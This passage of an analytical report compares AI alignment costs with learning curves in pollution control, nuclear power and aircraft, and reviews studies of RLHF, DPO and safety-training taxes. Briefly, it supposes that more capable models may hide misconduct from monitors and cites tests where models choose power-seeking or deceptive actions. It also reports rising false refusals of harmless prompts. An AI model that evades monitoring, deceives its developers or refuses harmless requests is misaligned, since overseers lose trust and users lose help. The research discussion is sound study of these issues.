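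The scrubber curve starts in 1976 and leaves out an earlier rise in costs that *Uncertainties in Technology Experience Curves for Energy-Economic Models* (Yeh and Rubin, 2011) describes. The first cost estimates were based on prototypes and on the assumption that cheap materials would be adequate and corrosion would be easy to control. When the early scrubbers proved unreliable, engineers redesigned them, and costs rose by as much as a factor of five. Costs began to fall only in the 1980s, after about a decade of experience. Yeh and Rubin suspect that new regulations had pushed companies to install first-generation equipment before anyone had time to learn from it.

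If costs fall 11% with each doubling, reversing a fivefold rise would take about 14 doublings. But the early price was for a scrubber that often didn't work, so one that did the job may never have been that cheap. Scrubbers were not unusual. In the 2007 study, Rubin and colleagues found early cost increases in four of seven industrial technologies, mainly because the first designs performed poorly.

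Alignment costs could follow the same path. A safeguard may look cheap until someone attacks it seriously and the developer has to pay for one that works. The developer's spending would then rise in the years when it was learning the most, and a study of only those years would report a negative learning rate.

### Nuclear power

Much of a nuclear reactor's design is meant to prevent and contain accidents, although the reactor itself is not a safety device. Building a safe reactor is therefore more like aligning a whole model than adding a monitor to one.

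Nuclear reactors in the United States got much more expensive as the industry gained experience. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) examined 107 plants and estimated a learning rate of -115%, which means that each doubling of the country's nuclear capacity multiplied the cost per unit of capacity by 2.15. An average over all reactors could hide learning within a particular design, so the paper also examined the four most-built standard designs separately. Costs rose in all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth.

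Safety rules, which many people blame for the increase, explain part of it. Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost increase for one widely used reactor design from 1976 to 1987 among 61 cost accounts. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase. Safety rules probably raised many of these costs by requiring more paperwork and redesign, but the accounts don't show by how much.

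The researchers modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site, and about another 30% to research and redesign, some of which also served safety. Most of the rest came from poorer performance on site that no safety rule had directly required. Interviews with construction workers showed that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

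The 30% figure applies only to the direct cost of one building, which accounted for 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so it can't be used to estimate how much safety rules added to the cost of nuclear power as a whole.

The American figures also don't hold safety constant, whereas the scrubber studies held the removal rate constant. Between 1987 and 2017, Westinghouse separated the containment's steel shell from its concrete so that air could flow between them and cool the reactor in an emergency with less help from operators. The shell had to be five times thicker, which was the largest single cause of the building's rising cost in that period, so some of the extra money bought a different kind of protection. Builders may also have been learning while costs rose. Yeh and Rubin cite a study by Cantor and Hewlett in which construction firms became significantly better with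 experience, but new regulations added more to costs than the learning saved.

France's nuclear programme offers a test of whether stable rules and standard designs are enough to keep construction costs from rising. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) describes the programme as arguably the most successful in any industrialised country, with central decisions, a high degree of standardisation and stable regulation. Grubler found that construction costs still rose substantially. Operating costs stayed flat, even though the reactors often had to run below full power to match demand.

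*Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* concludes that earlier studies overstated the rise in French reactor costs. It used construction costs that became public in 2012, from the Cour des Comptes, the French national auditor. The programme still ended with more expensive reactors, but costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. Moving to a new type seems to have cost more than practice on the old one saved.

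Cost trends also differed between countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering et al., 2016) covers overnight costs, which are construction costs without interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors ever built. Many countries had much milder increases than the United States, and some had periods of falling costs. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

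Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that the researchers had left out interest, and accused them of selecting data, partly by ignoring problems with the French figures. Koomey and colleagues also objected to including early experimental and demonstration reactors, which tend to be small and expensive for the power they produce and so can make later reactors look like an improvement.

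The objection about interest is strong if the question is what a reactor costs its owner, who pays interest for longer when a project takes twice as long, even if it uses the same labour and materials. Alignment's time-to-deployment tax is similar, because a count of staff hours and computing power would miss it. But overnight costs still help show whether builders need less labour and material as they gain experience. The variation between countries makes it hard to generalise from the American experience to nuclear power as a whole, and harder still to apply it to AI.

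### Bills that came in below the forecast

Safety work can cost less than expected without having become cheaper. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' forecasts for 28 rules with later studies of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three. For rules from the two main American agencies in the study, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, forecasts of unit cost were often accurate, and those that were wrong were too low about as often as too high.

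The totals were wrong because the regulators had often misjudged how much pollution or exposure a rule would remove. Suppose a regulator expects 100 factories to install $200,000 filters, for a total of $20 million, but only 60 do. The total cost is then $12 million, 40% below the forecast, even though each filter cost what the regulator predicted. The public also gets less protection than it was promised.

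The 1999 version of the study, which covered 25 rules, has several cases of this kind. Harrington and colleagues report that industry spent far less than expected on a 1976 coke oven standard, mainly because many companies didn't fully comply. For a cotton dust rule, the regulator had greatly overestimated the number of workers affected. Companies met a workplace lead standard mostly by giving workers protective gear instead of cleaning the air, which remained heavily contaminated years later.

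An AI developer's safety spending could come in under budget for the same reasons, even if alignment had not become cheaper. The company might have run only half the planned tests, or filtered a model's answers instead of correcting the model.

Unit costs were consistently lower than forecast for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits, and unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason. The American sulphur dioxide programme of 1990 cost less than expected partly because the technology improved. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers would remove 80% to 85% of the gas, but scrubbers typically removed about 95%. The forecasters had also missed about two million tons of reductions that would have happened without the programme, partly because railway deregulation made low-sulphur coal easier to use, so the programme had less pollution to cut.

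### Experience that doesn't last

Organisations can lose experience, although Wright's law assumes it only accumulates. Yeh and Rubin recount the well-known case of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. Its unit cost fell as production grew from 1972 to 1975, then rose after Lockheed cut production in late 1975. The company had laid off many experienced workers, and when production picked up again it was short of skilled people and parts. The cost of each aircraft rose above its price.

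Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* studied detailed production data for the same airliner and found evidence of forgetting as well as learning. Earlier research had mostly used data on military aircraft, whose makers face fewer uncertainties than makers of commercial aircraft. A firm has little chance to forget during a smooth production run, so data from such a run can make learning seem to last longer than it does.

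Forgetting can stop costs from falling with practice. Suppose a team completes one alignment job a year and loses 30% of its accumulated experience each year. Its effective experience can never exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3 jobs. With the exponent of 0.32 used earlier, its cost per job would level off at about 68% of the first job's cost. For a team that forgot nothing, the cost would reach 48% by the tenth job and keep falling.

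Safety organisations can lose skill too. Yeh and Rubin describe Sturm's study of nuclear plants from 1981 to 1991, which found that unplanned outages fell in Western countries but rose in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Sturm suggested that political and economic upheaval had led to staff turnover, trouble getting spare parts and poor training.

AI developers have one advantage over Lockheed, because training code, test suites and labelled data remain when staff leave. It is harder to record why a test exists or which warning signs to take seriously. The files can also go out of date. Prompts that worked against last year's model may be useless against this year's, so a developer can lose the benefit of experience even if no employees leave.

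### How alignment compares

Scrubber costs fell even though the American government tightened its rules in 1979 and again in 1990, so learning can continue when standards change. Changes during a project seem to do more damage. An official 1988 account of American reactor costs attributes the increase partly to constantly changing designs and repeated work, as builders tried to keep up with new requirements. Alignment is vulnerable to this problem because developers often find new kinds of failure late, as OpenAI did with its model for long tasks. A developer could keep its tests fixed for each release and save new ones for the next, though this would be reckless if the newly discovered failure was dangerous.

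Alignment does worst on repetition because AI developers change the product with every release. French reactor builders learned within a type of reactor, and Irwin and Klenow found that little learning carried over between generations of chips. Experience with American reactors also shows that using the same design on paper isn't enough if every site brings different problems.

Some alignment techniques carry over from one model to the next better than others. A scrubber treats the gas after it leaves the boiler, so engineers can use similar equipment at plants with different boilers. A monitor that reads a model's answers carries over in the same way, since successive models all produce text. A probe carries over less well, because each new model has different activations and the developer has to fit the probe again. RLHF changes the model itself, so the developer has to repeat the training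 for each new model but can reuse code and some data. This suggests that monitoring is the part of alignment most likely to follow a learning curve like the scrubber's. However, a more capable model may be better at hiding misconduct from a monitor that worked on its predecessor, whereas sulphur dioxide behaves the same way every year.

Shared suppliers helped power companies learn from one another. Japan began using catalytic reduction in the 1970s and Germany in the 1980s, while American coal plants installed their first units only in 1993. Rubin and colleagues explain that by then, experience abroad had helped show that American plants could use cheaper, less conservative designs. AI developers can similarly learn from one another through labelling companies, published methods and open-source tests. But a developer that keeps its best safeguards secret contributes little to this learning,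 and a method that depends on the internals of one company's model may be of little use to another company.

The American power companies also show why shared learning can discourage practice. They waited and got better equipment, which Japanese and German plants had helped to develop. If AI developers expect to benefit from each other's work, each has a reason to let others go first, and the experience may never accumulate. Governments overcame this problem in pollution control by requiring companies to act. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated more invention in sulphur dioxide control than public research spending did. Customers already create demand for RLHF because it makes products more attractive. There is little such demand for safeguards that customers never notice, just as there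 was little for scrubbers before 1970, when few American power companies had a reason to buy one.

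## Laboratory experiments on cheaper alignment training

The scrubber studies compared the cost of the same job from year to year. In alignment, the nearest equivalent is a laboratory experiment in which researchers train the same model with two methods and compare their costs and results. Both methods run on similar hardware at about the same time, and the model stays the same size, so the comparison avoids most of the things that distort a developer's accounts. If one method reaches the same level of safety for less money, a cheaper method exists.

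Such a result doesn't show that practice produced the method. University researchers developed and published several of the methods described here, so a developer with no experience can use them as easily as an experienced one. The result also doesn't show that leading developers now pay less for alignment. They may not have adopted the method, it may not work on their much larger models, or they may have spent the savings on more alignment work.

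### InstructGPT and the first performance taxes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human labels. GPT-3 learned to imitate example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and a reward model learned from the contractors' rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no new labels.

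Alignment training used little computing power compared with the original training of GPT-3. Training the largest model on the example answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the experimental runs, but Ouyang and colleagues report that the total cost, including both, was still a fraction of the cost of GPT-3.

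The performance tax was a bigger problem. After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) and translating from French. The training rewarded answers that contractors liked and did nothing to preserve skills that the contractors' prompts rarely required.

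OpenAI reduced the losses on every test by having the model keep practising its original task, predicting text from the pretraining data, while it learned to earn a higher reward. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Contractors liked its answers as much as before. OpenAI also tried a simpler method, a stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but this lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the reading scores. The 60 petaflop/s-days include the extra text prediction, so OpenAI removed most of the performance tax without making the development tax large.

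Anthropic reported an even better result a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to be both helpful and harmless, whereas InstructGPT's training had not targeted harmlessness. After this training, the small models did much worse on standard tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before without worked examples and about the same with them, even though Anthropic had not mixed in pretraining text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, had already found that milder interventions did not harm large models.

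Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted less in larger models. When Anthropic's researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in reward models that judged both, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. This is an effect of size, like Canale's exponents, so a developer that simply built bigger models would have seen its performance tax shrink even if its staff had learned nothing.

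Bai and colleagues mention another possible reason for the difference between small and large models. They had collected the human feedback on conversations with their 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models had to learn from text unlike what they would have written. Some of the gains were also modest. For example, alignment training improved the largest programming model, but giving the version without alignment training a few examples in its prompt worked slightly better.

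### Doing without human labels or a reward model

Since the computing was cheap, the obvious ways to save were to use fewer human labels and a simpler procedure. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness. The model answers a harmful request, then criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developer trains the reward model on these choices instead of workers' comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning as before.

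People still wrote the principles, and Anthropic still used human labels for helpfulness. Models trained with the method for too long became preachy or added stock phrases to their answers.

Lee and colleagues at Google estimated in *RLAIF* (2023) that a label cost about $0.67 from a human and about $0.06 from GPT-4, a saving of roughly 90%. In their test of summarising text, AI feedback worked almost as well as human feedback. People preferred the summaries of a model trained with AI feedback 71% of the time over those of a model that had only imitated examples, compared with 73% for a model trained with human feedback.

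The cost per label fell, but the cost of reaching a fixed safety target falls only if the developer doesn't need many more AI labels than human ones. Earlier practice also helped everyone in this case. GPT-4 could compare summaries sensibly because OpenAI had already paid people to teach it to follow instructions, and any newcomer could then use it for six cents a label.

Researchers at Stanford introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. It removes the reward model, which is expensive because it is itself a large language model. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that OpenAI made its reward model by removing the final layer of the fine-tuned language model and training the rest to output a single score.

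To see why a developer can do without it, start with what RLHF tries to achieve, which is a high reward without straying too far from the starting model. For any reward r, one can work out the ideal result. The probability that the ideal model gives answer y to prompt x is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets how strongly the developer penalises straying. Solving for the reward gives

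r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + c(x)

where π is the ideal model and c depends only on the prompt. When a worker compares two answers to the same prompt, c is the same for both and cancels out. The difference in reward therefore depends only on how much more likely each answer has become since training began. The developer can skip the reward model and adjust the main model directly to minimise

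-log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] - β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

where y_w is the answer the worker preferred, y_l is the other one, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Minimising this expression makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

The usual form of reinforcement learning for language models keeps four large models in memory: the model being trained, a frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a model that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the first two, and it doesn't require the model to keep generating new answers during training. In the Stanford experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning.

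DPO still needs comparisons, and in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of them. It therefore loses the benefit of fresh feedback, which Bai and colleagues had measured. They retrained their models about once a week on new feedback about the latest version. To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two models on data sets of equal size, one containing only early comparisons and the other an even mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. A developer can also give DPO fresh comparisons, but must then keep paying to collect them.

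### Repairing lost capability

Researchers have tried several ways of reducing the performance tax, which neither AI labels nor DPO is designed to prevent. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless. As the model's reward rose, it got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its performance on common sense questions improved at first and then declined.

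The best remedy they tried was also one of the simplest. Model averaging takes each parameter's value before and after RLHF and sets it somewhere in between:

θ_new = (1 - α)θ_before + αθ_after

With α at 0.5, every parameter ends up halfway. This needs no extra data and almost no computing. It gave a better trade-off between reward and lost capability than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early and penalising large changes to the parameters. It also beat mixing in pretraining data, the kind of repair OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, on common sense and translation, though not on reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that the sample of pretraining data was too small. It was four times as large as the RLHF data but only about 0.03% of the model's original training text, so it may have missed many of the skills it was supposed to preserve.

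Averaging with the original model can also undo some of the alignment. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measured how much, using Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that already followed instructions, and giving it safety training on 10,000 examples. In the table, the safety score is from StrongReject, which uses harmful requests, and the instruction-following score is from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Higher is better for both.

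| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 64.3 |
| Plain safety training | 90.5 | 57.3 |
| Averaged with the original | 66.7 | 61.7 |
| General data mixed in | 70.4 | 53.4 |
| Gradient projection | 87.4 | 63.0 |

Averaging restored more than half of the lost ability to follow instructions but removed about half of the safety gain. A different α might have done better, but with this one the averaged model would miss any safety target that plain training only just met.

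Gradient projection, the paper's own method, did much better. A gradient is the direction of change in a model's parameters that improves it fastest at some task. The method computes gradients for general skills, such as giving helpful and truthful answers, from one or two hundred examples of each skill. It then removes from every safety update the part that lies along those directions, so a small update should leave the general skills roughly unchanged. It has to recompute the directions regularly because they change as the model does.

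With gradient projection, the model kept nearly all of its ability to follow instructions but scored three points lower on safety than with plain safety training. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49, about 60% longer. Mixing in general data took over four hours. Compared with plain safety training, gradient projection lowers the performance tax but raises the development tax, which is worthwhile for a developer that trains a model once and serves it to millions of people. It worked less well on Llama 3.1 8B, where it recovered about three of the ten points lost in plain safety training.

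The paper's headline figure makes the method look better than it should. The figure is the average percentage change on ten tests of safety and general ability, and for Qwen with this kind of training, gradient projection raises it from 33.9% to 39.1%. That increase comes entirely from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall on which the model scored 3.3% before training, 0.8% after plain training and 3.6% with gradient projection. Because the starting score was so low, these small differences become large percentage changes. Without SimpleQA, the average would have fallen from about 46% to 42%. The researchers recommend relying on the individual scores.

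In the same experiments, safety training with DPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score for following instructions from 67.3 to 41.2. Qwen lost only about a point, but its safety score also rose much less, to 63.6. Comparing only lost capability would therefore have made DPO look better on Qwen than it was.

A developer can also start alignment much earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The paper then tested each model on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. In scenarios that the documents had not covered, the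 rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 34% and 9%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to post-training, because its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not AI systems seeking power or deceiving their developers. The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each kind, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

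Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, so gaining experience with this method would be very expensive. But the researchers also found a shortcut, which was to train a finished base model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the synthetic documents. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen such documents throughout, and its average capability score was 47%. One billion tokens is about 0.2% of the original training. If computing time is proportional to the amount of text, the shortcut takes a few dozen chip-hours, plus the cost of generating the documents. A team could try dozens of versions for a small part of the cost of one full run.

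### The tax on reasoning models

By 2024, it was reasonable to think that RLHF did little or no harm to large models' capabilities. Developers then began to release reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading reasoning models were often as vulnerable as earlier models, or more so, although better reasoning might have been expected to make them safer.

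In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability such models lost when they were made safe again. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary Qwen model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, taken from one of two data sets. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. SafeChain contains long chains of reasoning written by another model. The reasoning score in the table is the average on three mathematics and science tests.

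| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal made the model very safe but lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, more than it had gained from reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only seven points, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful questions, nearly twice as many as before reasoning training. Because the two versions differed so much in safety, the results don't show which data set would reduce reasoning less at the same level of safety.

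The development tax in this experiment was almost nothing. Training took ten minutes on eight chips with DirectRefusal and fifteen with SafeChain. However, counting only computing power makes alignment look much less demanding than it was.

The performance loss came back partly because the type of model had changed, but the method had changed too. Huang and colleagues trained only on safety examples and, like OpenAI before it fixed InstructGPT, did nothing to preserve other skills. Their procedure was inspired by DeepSeek's R1, but they call it a simplified version of what developers do. DeepSeek reports that its own final stage of training aims to refine reasoning while making the model helpful and harmless, so the 31-point loss is not an estimate of any loss in DeepSeek's training.

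Much of the damage to reasoning comes from the choice of training data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models reason worse after training on text unlike their own. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rephrase the safety examples in its own words, and kept the original wherever the rewrite rambled or commented on the task. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten ones cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was slightly lower with the rewritten examples, at 96.3% compared with 99.5%.

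This fits the suspicion of Bai and colleagues that their large models did well partly because the feedback was about text those models had written. It also fits a result from Huang and colleagues. Training on SafeChain, whose reasoning came from a DeepSeek model, lowered a related DeepSeek model's score on a science test by one point, compared with seven or eight points for the other two reasoning models. But rewriting did not fully solve the problem with STAR-1, a more carefully made data set of safety reasoning, where it raised the reasoning score only from 40.7% to 44.1%. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively, so developers may also be able to use fewer examples.

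By November 2026, the loss of reasoning ability from safety training had almost disappeared in one set of experiments. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, with GPT-4o scoring whether the model's reasoning recognised a harmful request, whether the reasoning and answer avoided harmful content and agreed with each other, and whether the answer offered something useful. The model trained on mathematics, programming and other subjects at the same time. When a safety update conflicted with a reasoning update, the method removed the conflicting part.

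For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge fell only slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8. The score on one of these, a programming test called LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which small gains on three of the other tests only partly offset. Sun and colleagues also applied the method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That run took 500 training steps on 1,024 chips, so the performance tax was low but the development tax was much larger than in the ten-minute experiment.

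Sun and colleagues compared their method with several others on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the others lowered performance by two to six points. The performance loss from alignment training does seem to have returned with reasoning models, but competent methods kept it far below 31 points. Some of the remedies were also old. Mixing in general training dates back to InstructGPT, and removing conflicting updates is older than language models. This is more encouraging than what Irwin and Klenow found in memory chips, where little learning carried over to the next generation. However, the knowledge that carried over here was published, and the experiments don't measure how much a developer's own experience would have added.

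### Costs that capability tests miss

Sun and colleagues nearly eliminated the safety tax, which they define as a loss of reasoning ability. But on three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, their 7-billion-parameter model's average false refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%. Without special training on harmless prompts, it would have been 47.7%. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so they would see far fewer refusals. A fixed safety target with a strict limit on false refusals could still rule out the method, however well the model does at mathematics.

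Refusals are the easiest part of this loss to count. Yoon and colleagues compared four open models with copies altered to stop refusing. They found that refusals explained most of the difference in helpfulness on the hardest set of prompts. On two other sets, the aligned models refused hardly more often than the altered copies, yet the judge still often preferred the copies' answers. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one answer because it was more practical or covered more.

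Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In many cases it also reduced harmful answers by less. In Chinese, it reduced harmful answers almost as much as in English but still reduced helpfulness more in most of the models. The gap was generally wider for languages with less training data. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 had larger gaps than Llama 3.3, even though their developers emphasise support for many languages.

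The usual tests of mathematics, science and instruction-following are in English and rarely trigger a model's safeguards. A new training method could therefore eliminate all the performance loss from alignment training on those tests, yet still leave a Korean speaker who asks how to kill a computer process with a worse answer than before.

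## What developers have spent on preference training

Preference training looks cheap in a laboratory because researchers usually start with the data, the code and a base model. A developer building an assistant has to pay for all of these, and for failed attempts. Few developers publish these costs, so much of the evidence consists of estimates by people who have worked on similar projects. Most of the figures are for post-training, which is all the training a model receives after its main training, including RLHF and much else.

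### From InstructGPT to Olmo 3

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The alignment training used less than 2% as much computing power as GPT-3's main training, so most of the money probably went on staff, labellers and experiments. Leike thought most of this cost did not depend on model size, but he expected developers to spend more on aligning expensive models because more depends on them.

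For Llama 2, an open model, Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, and the cumulative total doubled eight times in about three months. Annotators worked more efficiently as they got used to the task, which is learning by doing. But Meta was also adding annotators, and the paper's batch records don't include hours or pay, so a learning rate can't be calculated from them.

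The average comparison also grew from 547 tokens to 1,008, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations. Each comparison was probably less useful for training the reward model, because annotators more often found the two answers almost equally good as the chat model improved. Meta's safety reward model matched annotators' choices on 94% of the safety comparisons in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% of those in which the difference was negligible. The cost of a comparison could therefore have fallen while the cost of improving the chat model by a given amount rose.

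In *The state of post-training in 2025* (Interconnects, 2025), Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), estimated the full cost of post-training three generations of Llama. He put it at far below $1 million for the first Llama, $10 million to $20 million for Llama 2, and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1 in 2024. Lambert thinks Meta used a similar amount of preference data for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and attributes the cost of Llama 3.1 partly to larger models and a post-training team of about 200 people. These figures are rough, and another Interconnects post gives $10 million to $20 million or more for Llama 2's preference data alone.

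Post-training's share of Llama 2's budget also depends heavily on which other expenses are counted. Dataku's *The real cost of training Llama 2* estimates that computing for the main training of all four model sizes cost about $3 million to $4 million at Meta's own costs, or $10 million at Amazon's prices. Post-training would then have cost at least as much as main training. But this leaves out the experiments behind the main training, which can cost more than the training itself. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took only about 10% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. If final runs made up the same share of spending on Llama 2's main training and the experiments behind it, post-training's share of the total would fall to between 9% and 42%.

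Ai2 has published much more than Meta. With *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) released the data, code and settings they used to post-train Llama 3.1 base models. The final runs for the 70-billion-parameter version took about 7,300 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour), which would cost about $15,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Lambert estimates that the whole project cost more than $1 million, even though Ai2 bought no human data. Even allowing for the other model sizes, most of that money must have gone on developing the method rather than on the final runs.

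A year later, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Olmo 3* how long Ai2 took to train a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from scratch. On 1,024 chips, main training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. They priced the whole 56 days at $2.75 million. Post-training took 16% of that time, so its share of the cost is about $440,000. That amount includes repeated runs with different settings but not the research that led to the recipe.

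| Model | Disclosed | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost |
| Llama (early 2023) | | Far below $1 million |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 1,418,091 comparisons | $10–20 million |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | | More than $50 million |
| Tülu 3, 70B (2024) | 7,300 GPU-hours in final runs | More than $1 million for the project |
| Olmo 3, 32B (2025) | 9 of 56 days of training | $440,000 for computing |

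### The price of a label

Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $5 to $20. Dividing Lambert's estimate of Llama 2's cost by its number of comparisons gives $7 to $14, but this only weakly supports the range because the estimate was based partly on data costs. *The Economics of Alignment* uses a much lower figure from Lee and colleagues, $0.67. At that price, all of Llama 2's comparisons would have cost less than $1 million. Lambert's range is more plausible for Llama 2 because its annotators wrote their own prompts and judged conversations that averaged almost four turns.

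AI labels have become cheaper. Lee and colleagues put the price at $0.06 per label in 2023, and Lambert estimated it at less than $0.01 in early 2025. The falling price of running models could explain all of that drop.

Human labels appear to have become more expensive, but the work has changed. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* assumes a price of $100 for each human-made example used to train reasoning. AI systems now do many of the easy comparisons, leaving people with the work that requires a lawyer or a doctor. That shift would raise the average price of a human label even if every individual task had become cheaper. None of these estimates tracks the price of the same task over time.

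Old labels may also be of little use for training the next model. Interconnects describes a failed attempt at Hugging Face to reuse preference data collected for one model on another, though it involved only a small data contract. Meta collected new comparisons before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on answers from a newer version of the model being tuned. Ten million old labels may therefore give a developer less of an advantage than they appear to.

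### Data suppliers and reinforcement learning since 2024

Spending on human data has grown sharply. Scale AI, a labelling company, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. Its rival Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Some of Mercor's growth may have come from customers who left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it, and these moves would not have increased total spending.

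The growth continued in 2026. The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relayed figures from a Mercor financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, and paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. By June its annualized revenue had reached $2 billion. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put the annualized revenue of Handshake, another supplier, at nearly $1 billion. *Feeding the machine* gives rough estimates of over $10 billion a year for the whole industry, but warns that no good statistics exist.

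Zhu and Kang calculate that labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. However, they compare labelling suppliers' revenue from all customers with the cost of the final training runs of six models. If final runs are a tenth of research computing, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI, labelling cost less than a third as much as research computing.

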